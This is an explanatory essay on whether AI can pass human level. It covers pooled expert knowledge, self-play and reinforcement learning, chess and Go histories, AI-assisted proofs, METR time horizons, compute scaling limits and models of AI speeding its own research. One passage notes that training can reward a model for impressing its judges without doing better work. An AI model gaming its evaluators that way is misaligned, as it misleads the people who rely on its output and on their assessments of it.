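If a model learns only from experts' answers and gives each answer as often as they do, its expected score is the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best expert's. The proof depends on both conditions, which developers can change.

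### Combining what many people know

If 70% of the people who wrote about a question got it right, a model that imitates them perfectly gives the right answer a probability of 70%. If the model picks answers at random in those proportions, it will be right 70% of the time, but if it always picks the most probable answer, it will be right every time. Developers control this with a setting called temperature. When the temperature is near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable continuation.

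This works like a majority vote. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such judges, the majority is right 92% of the time.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested the idea on chess, with models trained only on records of online games. One model saw only players rated up to 1,000, and another saw players rated up to 1,300. With the temperature near zero, both played at about 1,500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did no better than those players. The likely reason is that weak players make many different blunders, which cancel out, while stronger players' moves are more alike.

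Voting doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake. If the three judges all learned from one faulty textbook, they will make the same errors, and the majority will still be right only 70% of the time. Scattered mistakes do little harm. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on invented facts from 100 simulated experts, each of whom was right about only 20% of the facts. The model got over 80% right. For a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones.

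Abreu and colleagues also describe two ways a model can beat every individual source without a vote. People tend to write more about what they know, so if lawyers write most of the text about contracts, a model can learn the lawyers' answer even when most of the public would get it wrong. A model can also combine facts from different people. If one writer knows who taught a composer and another knows where that teacher was born, the model may be able to work out where the composer's teacher was born, though neither writer could.

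Pooling of this kind probably explains much of AI's lead on tests of knowledge, such as *GPQA Diamond*, the set of graduate-level science questions. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research organisation, reports that experts answering questions in their own field got 81% right and the best model got 95%. Highly skilled people from other fields got 22%, which is worse than guessing. The lab says the models' lead shows broad recall more than an ability to do science.

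Pooling lets a model beat each of its sources, but pooling can't easily explain a discovery that none of them was close to making. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say their chess results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Learning from something other than people's answers helps a model find such solutions.

### Learning from results

AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, learned without any human games. It worked roughly as follows:

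1. A network with random settings suggests moves. At first they are nonsense.
2. Before each move, the program uses the network to look ahead through possible continuations, and so finds a better move than the network's first suggestion.
3. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules decide who won.
4. Training adjusts the network towards the moves that looking ahead favoured, and makes it better at predicting the winner.
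5. The improved network plays the next games, so its opponent improves as fast as it does.

The program played itself millions of times, according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* An earlier version of AlphaGo had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that by October the self-taught program could beat that version in 89 games out of 100. Human skill did not limit the program, because its score came from the rules of Go.

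Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks applies the same idea to language models, with a program marking each attempted solution right or wrong. In Go, somebody wins almost every game, so the program always has something to learn. But if a language model fails at every attempt on a hard problem, all its attempts get the same mark and it learns nothing from them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems a model needs to learn from to extend its abilities.

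### New ability, or better use of the old?

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives language models new abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after the training using "pass@*k*", the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. The trained models did better with one try, but the original models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics test, the original model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries.

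A made-up example shows how this can happen. The original model solves problem A on 10% of tries and problem B on 2%. Training raises A to 80% but lowers B to zero. The average success rate on a single try rises from 6% to 40%. But over 256 tries, the original model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model will solve only A.

Later experiments partly support this view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. Before that training, the model could solve all 29 when it had 64 tries at each.

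Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* that an original model and its trained version favoured different continuations at only about 4% of the points in a solution. They had the original model write the solutions but used the trained model's choice at those points. This raised the original model's accuracy on competition problems from 10% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Making the original model favour its own most probable solutions more strongly brought no such gain. Training had therefore changed a few important decisions that the original model rarely got right.

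*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends the opposite view, that training improves simple skills until the model can combine them into solutions it could not produce before. Some arithmetic makes this plausible. If a solution takes 30 steps and the model gets each step right half the time, it will get them all right about once in a billion tries. If training raises the success rate to 95% a step, the model will get them all right 21% of the time. The ability to solve the whole problem is then new in practice, even though each step uses an old skill.

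So the disagreement is partly about what to call "new". Even if the sceptics are right, that wouldn't mean progress stops at human level, because a model may find, once in ten thousand tries, a solution that no person has ever found. Yue and colleagues also studied models far smaller than frontier models, and they suggest that longer training and more interaction with an environment might add abilities that current methods don't.

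### Speed, copies and longer reasoning

A model no better than a good professional could still achieve more than any professional. It takes more than twenty years to raise and educate a mathematician, but a company can run as many copies of a trained model as it has computers for. If one attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of at least one success.

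That calculation holds only if we can reliably recognise the successful attempt and the attempts fail for different reasons. Copies of one model share its blind spots, and if they all lack a necessary idea, 500 attempts are no better than one.

Speed has a similar limit. Faster hardware would let a model do years of human work in weeks, but only where it doesn't have to wait for something slow, such as a clinical trial. Extra time also doesn't always make up for a missing ability. Longer reasoning helps a great deal in mathematics, but it barely helped with the visual puzzles on which people easily beat models.

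### How long did machines take to cross the human range?

If human level were a natural stopping point, machines should have slowed down there in the past. Chess has the longest record. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) tracks programs by their Elo ratings, which rise with wins and fall with losses. A program reached a beginner's rating of about 800 in 1957. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, but the best program's rating didn't pass the highest human rating until 2006, when the program reached 2,902. By 2020 the best program was rated 3,558.

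By these figures, programs gained about 43 points a year until they reached the level of the best human, and about 47 a year afterwards. The 1957 rating is a rough estimate, but progress shows no sign of slowing at human level.

AI Impacts collected similar dates for other tasks:

| Task | Beginner or untrained person | Top or trained person | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
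| English draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft (video game) | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 |
| Naming objects in photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The last two rows don't compare AI with the best human. In Korzekwa (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, the 2018 date marks a win over a strong professional who ranked about 13th in the world that year. For photographs, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) took its upper standard from the better of two people who had practised the task, and its lower standard from five people who hadn't. Few people have ever trained seriously at this task, so the range may be narrow.

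Progress in draughts did stop, but at a limit set by the game, and only after programs had passed the best human players. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) records that in 2007 researchers worked out how either side can always force a draw from the start.

These histories support step 4, but they give less support to the expectation that superhuman AI will arrive soon. In the board games, machines took decades to get from beginner to champion, so AI that matches an average person could still be a long way from matching the best experts.

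Language models have improved faster, at least on tests. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* estimates that, on technical and scientific benchmarks, models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in the relevant field in 2025. The paper has only two to four scores for most of its human groups, so these dates are approximate. It also leaves out benchmarks that are easy for people but hard for models.

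### Results that no person had reached

AlphaGo Zero wasn't trained on human games, so it can't show whether a model that starts from human text can surpass human level. The mathematical results from November 2026 are much better evidence.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes below any given number can be from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it together. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to a setting where two ideas could be combined. Alpöge says Claude supplied a key idea near the end. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) notes that this is probably more Lean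 than people have ever written.

Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities with similar formulas. For a matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can find the determinant of a large matrix quickly. The proofs show that no method can find the permanent using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the matrix's size (for example, as its square or cube). In *VP ≠ VNP*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

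The day after that, OpenAI released a proof about how many steps it takes to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices. The method taught in schools takes about *n*³ steps, and decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. In October, OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and the November proof shows that no method can do better. Andreas Maier (2026) describes the result in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

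Nobody had solved these problems, so the models can't have copied the proofs from their training data. The matrix result is especially hard to explain as pooled opinion, because many researchers expected the exponent to be 2 and a vote among them could well have been wrong. The models may have combined known techniques from more fields than any one person has mastered. Even so, they got further than all the mathematicians who had worked on these problems without AI. At least in mathematics, training on human text doesn't prevent a model from going beyond what people have achieved.

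### Where the ceiling may still hold

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because software can check a proof completely. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

Where no program can check the work, developers often rely on people's judgement. A model then gets no reward for qualities its judges don't notice. It can still surpass the people who do the work, since someone who can't play the violin can often tell a fine violinist from a mediocre one. But judging gets harder near the top of a field, where judges disagree, and harder still when the result takes years to appear, as with a school reform. Training can also reward a model for impressing its judges without doing better work. In the persuasion experiments, for example,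 inaccurate claims seemed to change minds about as well as accurate ones.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's comparison fits this pattern in part. At the end of August 2026, the best models were ahead of every human group in scientific knowledge, about level with skilled generalists on long practical tasks, and behind experts on abstract visual puzzles. The gap on puzzles has probably narrowed since. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, one of the main puzzle tests, according to figures quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The lab's data are also sparse, with scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test and test-taker.

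### Measuring ability that people can't match

Test scores can make AI progress seem to stop at human level even when it doesn't. If people score 95% on a test, no model can beat them by more than 5 points. The forum post *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* suggests this limit may partly explain why progress on many benchmarks appears to slow near the human score.

Competition avoids the problem, because a player can always be better than the current best. Under the Elo system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should on average win this share of the points:

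1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

The best chess program of 2020 was rated 676 points above the highest human rating. If the human and computer ratings are comparable, the program should score about 98% of the points against the best human player in history, counting a draw as half a win.

The Arena leaderboard rates language models in a similar way, by asking people to choose between two models' answers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic's best model at 1,503 points and OpenAI's at 1,481 as of March 2026, so voters should prefer Anthropic's about 53% of the time. But the winner depends on the voters' judgment, not on fixed rules as in chess. If two models are both better than the voters can judge, the ratings may mostly reflect style.

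Another option is to have AI set questions that no expert can answer. But difficulty alone proves little, because anyone with a computer can multiply two enormous primes and ask others to find them from the product, which may be practically impossible. Unsolved problems in mathematics are a fairer test, though they don't form a scale, because nobody knows how hard a problem is until someone has solved it.

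People could confirm the answer to the Riemann hypothesis without following the reasoning. Reading the proof at one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Yates (2026) notes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts still have to examine what Lean has checked, including whether the theorem in the code is the one people wanted to prove.

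That is manageable for a famous conjecture, which takes only a few lines to state. Nothing like Lean exists for an economic policy or a novel. If a model gave better advice on such things than any expert, the experts might rate its advice lower wherever it disagreed with them.

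## How fast is AI improving, and can the pace last?

In mathematics, AI has passed human level and kept improving. Whether it does the same in most other work by 2030 depends on how fast it is improving and how long the causes of that improvement can keep growing.

Exam scores are a poor measure of how fast AI is improving, because a five-point gain may be much harder near the top of the scale than in the middle. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, instead measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index with no maximum.

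### How METR measures a time horizon

A task that takes a skilled person a whole day is usually harder than one that takes five minutes. METR based a measure of AI ability on this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

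1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average.
2. The AI model tries each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and people check the suspicious ones for cheating.
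3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

The curve has the form

P(*T*) = 1 / (1 + (*T*/*H*)^*β*),

where *T* is the length of the task, *H* is the time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *T* = *H*, the result is ½. Suppose that *H* is 27 hours and *β* is 1. The model should then succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 6¾ hours, but only 25% of those that take 81 hours.

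The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. METR's professionals come to each task without background knowledge, so a 27-hour task is one that would take a new employee 27 hours, and someone who already knew the project would need less time.

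The table gives some of the horizons in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Range of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |

METR updated its results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Over the whole period from 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

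### From 27 hours to a working year

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, it follows the formula

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*),

where *H*₀ is the horizon now, *t* is the time from now and *d* is the doubling time. To find when the horizon reaches some length *H*, we can rearrange this as *t* = *d* × log₂(*H*/*H*₀).

A person works about 2,000 hours in a year. Going from 27 hours to 2,000 is a 74-fold increase, or about 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months each, the doublings would take about 22 months, until the autumn of 2028. At seven months each, they would take about 44 months, until the summer of 2030.

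A one-year horizon is not a special threshold. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, describe the METR trend as flawed but still the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. Kokotajlo had thought that replacing a company's software engineers would take an AI with a horizon of three working years, at 80% success. He cut this to one year after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. A threefold change in the target adds or removes only 1.6 doublings, which take about six months at the current rate.

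### Why the extrapolation could fail

Errors in timing the human professionals matter less than one might expect. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for them. If the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only 1.2 doublings and would move the date in the example by about four months. Counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raises horizons by 28–47%, since a task that many people fail is harder than the times of those who succeeded suggest. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people.

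The shortage of long tasks is more serious. In January 2026, only 31 of METR's 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Soon afterwards, according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks over eight hours at least some of the time. The test was running out of tasks that models couldn't do. By May, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

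The new tasks in the November update help, but changing the tasks also changes the trend. When METR revised its set in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131. Testing on 2,000-hour tasks would also be extremely expensive, because having five people each do the same task would take five working years in total.

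Doubling the length of a task may not always make it harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily for longer ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This probably made progress look too fast in 2023 and 2024, when the best models' horizons were in that range. It can't explain the later growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, which was all above 30 minutes. The horizon rose from 1 hour to 5.3 hours in those nine months, doubling every 3.7 months.

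Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for most work. If *β* is 1, the horizon at 80% success is a quarter of the horizon at 50%, so models reach a given task length at 80% two doublings later than at 50%. The horizon at 99% is 1/99 of the horizon at 50%, which makes the delay 6.6 doublings, or two years at the current rate. METR finds that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. It hasn't measured the 99% horizon, because that would need many more tasks, most of them very short.

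These figures come mainly from software and related work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other abilities, including self-driving and using a computer, with less reliable data. It found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some job is a thousand times shorter than in software but doubles just as fast, it is about ten doublings behind, or three years at 3.6 months per doubling. The size of the gap therefore matters less than whether AI's horizon in that job is growing at a similar rate.

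The November update gives reasons to doubt this for work that depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on the tasks that are hard to score, but nobody has a doubling time for those.

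*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these trends with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI's performance on work inside the two companies. Extrapolating from benchmark scores, Naam gets a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

The gap is probably exaggerated. METR's 27-hour horizon in November was for 50% success, so an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours two months earlier looks too high. Some real requests are also impossible or badly explained. If a fifth are, even a perfect worker could complete at most 80%. But Naam's comparison shows that a company can't use a horizon measured on tidy, self-contained tasks to predict how much of its everyday work AI will finish unaided.

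### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch's index covers a wider range of tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that it borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

Epoch finds the model capabilities, benchmark difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope is how quickly scores rise with capability. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI, a puzzle test with a slope of 0.21, and about 35 on WeirdML, a machine-learning test with a slope of 0.08. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which developed the method, points out that the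 method can also detect a sudden acceleration, because it puts old and new models on one scale.

Only the gaps between models' scores are meaningful, because Epoch AI chose the scale's two reference points. According to its *Epoch Capabilities Index* page, it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 this autumn, and Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 174 in November. The highest score therefore rose 24 points in the fifteen months after GPT-5, more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Differences of a point or two are less meaningful, because Epoch recalculates every score when new results come in. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 in Lee's article and 166 in Mantell and Stewart's October newsletter.

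When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still held, Claude Fable 5.2's 24-point lead over GPT-5 would equal 4.8 doublings, for a horizon of about 100 hours. METR's highest figure that month was 27 hours. Naam's extrapolation converts one measure into the other. The two used different tasks, but the mismatch is a good reason not to make that conversion.

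*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum post from August 2026, raises a deeper objection. It argues that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, because a small gain in score might reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. If so, questions such as "is AI accelerating?" have no definite answer. This is a fair criticism of any claim that AI is now, say, twice as capable as it was last year. It is a weaker objection to the claim that AI will pass human level soon, which only requires judging whether AI does a stated task better than the best experts.

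### What has been driving the improvement

Todd's *The Case for AGI by 2030* names four drivers of AI progress: training larger models on more data, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, and software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. All four depend on more computing power and research.

The computing power ("compute") used to train the largest models has grown more than fourfold a year since about 2011. Researchers have also found better algorithms, which cut the compute needed for a given result about tenfold every two years, or roughly threefold a year. Todd multiplies the two to get a twelvefold yearly increase in "effective compute". *AISafety.info* uses slightly lower figures and gets about tenfold. Both estimates are from early 2025.

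At twelvefold a year, the increase over the five years from GPT-4's release in 2023 to 2028 would be about 250,000 times (12⁵). Todd estimates a similar increase, about 300,000 times, between GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, and GPT-4.

Developers also need more training data. GPT-4 was already trained on the most easily accessible text on the internet. Todd cites an Epoch analysis that found there would still be enough data for a far larger training run by 2028. Models can also produce training data. For example, a developer can have a model attempt 100,000 mathematics problems, then train the next model on the attempts that reach the right answer. This helps much less in fields where results are hard to check.

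Reinforcement learning brought quick gains partly because developers had spent so little on it. In 2023 GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on GPQA Diamond's science questions. In 2024 OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to GPT-4o to make o1, which got 70% right. The Chinese company DeepSeek probably spent only about $1 million on computing for R1's reinforcement learning, when the largest companies could afford a thousand times as much.

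But a company can make that jump only once. If reinforcement learning goes from 1% of a company's training compute to 50%, the compute for reinforcement learning grows fiftyfold on top of the growth in the total. After that, it can grow little faster than the total. For this reason, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, posted on LessWrong in early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. It hadn't slowed by November 2026, though the prediction also covers 2027. Time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year, the rate in the post's title.

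The cost of letting a model reason for longer is different, because the company pays it again for every answer. A hundred times more reasoning costs about a hundred times as much. Falling prices offset some of that cost. Stewart reports in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch found the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did.

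### Each gain costs more than the last

On many benchmarks, each tenfold increase in training compute has brought a similar gain in score. In symbols,

score = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(compute),

where *a* and *b* depend on the benchmark. Suppose that *b* is 5 and that a company has spent $10 million on compute. The next 5 points take its total to $100 million, the 5 after that to $1 billion and the next 5 to $10 billion. These are diminishing returns: the gains are equal, but each costs ten times as much as the one before.

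A steady rise in scores therefore shows that the inputs have been growing exponentially. If compute instead grew by a fixed amount each year, from 10 units to 20, 30 and then 40, the yearly gains would be about 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6 points. Scores would still rise without limit, as the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … does, but each further point would take longer to gain.

Research also has diminishing returns. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that each improvement to algorithms takes more work to find than the last. AI companies kept up a steady pace by hiring more researchers every year and giving them more computing power to try out ideas.

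How severe diminishing returns look also depends on what we measure. If every 5 points on Epoch's index double the time horizon, each 5-point gain adds more hours than the one before. A company could pay ten times as much for the same gain in points and still consider it a bargain, because a model that can finish a week's project may be worth far more than one that can finish a day's.

### Why the inputs can't keep growing like this

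Todd argues that investment and the research workforce can't keep growing at their current rates much beyond 2030, and dates the end of this growth to between 2028 and about 2032. So by around then, either AI will be able to speed up its own development or progress will probably slow significantly, though Todd allows for something in between. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

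Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has projected that a training run of the size Todd expects by 2028 will cost about $10 billion. If spending then grew 2.6 times a year, the rate *AISafety.info* gave, a run would cost roughly $68 billion in 2030 and $457 billion in 2032. In early 2025, Google, Microsoft and Meta each made between $50 billion and $100 billion a year in profit. At that level, the 2030 run would take about a year's profit from one of them, and the 2032 run would take more than a year's profit from all three.

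Power is a similar problem. The energy efficiency of leading AI hardware improves by about 40% a year, according to *But won't we run out of data*, part of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a run of the same length needs 4/1.4 ≈ 2.9 times more power each year. After five years it would need about 190 times as much, and power stations and transmission lines take years to build.

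While AI uses a small share of the world's chips, AI companies can get more by outbidding other buyers. Once they use most of the advanced chips, they can get more only as fast as manufacturers add factories. The number of researchers can't grow rapidly for long either. A field of 10,000 people that doubled every year would need about 10 million after ten years.

The same companion page argues that none of this is a fundamental obstacle. A person runs on about 100 watts and learns from far less data than a language model, so intelligence can be much more efficient, and researchers who run short of data or power will look for ways to use less. They have a good record, since the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But Todd already counts this halving as a threefold yearly gain from algorithms. If compute stopped growing, algorithms would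 have to improve twelvefold a year to make up for it. The brain shows that much better algorithms are possible, but researchers may not find them in time.

Better models earn more, which makes money a less rigid limit on progress. In early 2025, revenue from frontier models was above $10 billion a year and more than tripling annually, faster than training costs were growing. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that Anthropic's revenue kept growing about tenfold a year after passing $10 billion a year. Revenue growth can postpone the limit but not remove it, because $10 billion that tripled every year would reach $2.4 trillion after five years and nearly $600 trillion after ten, several times the size of today's world economy.

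Reaching the limit wouldn't stop progress. Suppose spending on training stayed flat from 2030, but chips still gave 1.35 times more computation per dollar each year and algorithms still improved threefold. Effective compute would grow about fourfold a year instead of twelvefold. Since scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute, they would improve at about 56% of the earlier pace. The true figure would probably be lower, because improving algorithms depends on the same researchers and chips.

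The near-term outlook depends on how far AI gets before its inputs become scarce. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working year in 2028, when Todd expects the inputs still to be growing. If the doubling time returns to seven months, it will reach a working year in 2030, just as money, power and chips are likely to run short.

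## Will AI speed up its own improvement?

If money, power and chips do run short around 2030, AI could still keep improving quickly by doing more of the research itself. The extreme case is I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion", in which each machine designs a better one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for the late stage when an AI system designs and develops its successor without people, and says "We are not there yet". Self-improvement in the broader sense, with AI doing a growing share of AI research, has clearly begun. People disagree about how much it speeds up progress and whether the speed-up will lead to further speed-ups.

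### The loop as an equation

Better AI can do more research, which speeds up progress, but research also has diminishing returns. A simple equation shows which effect wins:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^(1−*b*) × *R*^*c*

Here *A* is the level of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given set of computers, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast *A* is rising. *R* is research effort, and *k* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent *b* is how much harder ideas become to find as *A* rises, and *c* is the return to effort. Doubling the effort makes progress twice as fast if *c* is 1, but only 1.4 times as fast if *c* is 0.5. METR (2026) introduces a paper by two METR researchers and seven other economists on simple models of how AI may speed up AI research.

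Suppose first that people do all the research, and that *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.6. A company that has been hiring steadily suddenly gets ten times as much research effort, then goes on growing as before. Progress speeds up at once, but the easy ideas run out sooner, so the pace gradually returns to what it was. Eventually *A* is about four times what it would otherwise have been (10^0.6 ≈ 4), or two doublings higher. To sustain the faster pace, the company would have to keep increasing its effort faster than before.

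Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* doubles whenever *A* does. Each doubling of *A* is twice as large an increase as the one before, but *A* grows 2^(1−*b*+*c*) times as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(*b*−*c*) times as long.

If *b* is 1 and *c* is 1.4, that number is 2^(−0.4) ≈ 0.76. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes about 9, the one after that 7, and then 5. At that rate, any number of doublings would fit into 1/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 4 years. Real software would reach some limit long before that, but it could improve enormously on the way.

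If *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.6, each doubling takes 2^0.4 ≈ 1.32 times as long as the one before. The first doubling again takes 12 months, the second 16, the third 21, and the tenth about 12 years. In both cases AI does all the research and keeps improving itself, but an explosion needs *c* to be larger than *b*.

### Why a shortage of computing power weakens the loop

AI researchers have to test most ideas to find out whether they work, and these experiments use computing power separate from that used to train released models. Doubling the number of researchers without adding computers for their experiments will not double progress.

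Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which progress depends on

labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45.

Suppose research effort *R* follows this formula and the supply of experimental compute is fixed. When *A* doubles, labour doubles but *R* grows only by a factor of 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46. This has the same effect as multiplying *c* by 0.55. In the explosive example, *c* falls from 1.4 to 0.77, so each doubling takes 2^0.23 ≈ 1.17 times as long as the last and progress slows instead of accelerating. With *b* at 1, *c* would have to be above 1.8 for progress to accelerate.

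That formula still lets enough labour make up for any shortage of compute. Labour and compute may be more like cooks and ovens. One way to write this is

*R* = 2 / (1/labour + 1/compute),

which gives an effort of 1 when both inputs are 1. Ten times the labour raises it to 1.8, and unlimited labour never gets it past 2. In that case the loop would soon stop, however clever the AI researchers were.

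In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute. They fitted two versions of an economic model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The two versions gave conflicting answers, and nobody yet knows which is closer to the truth.

### What METR found at Anthropic

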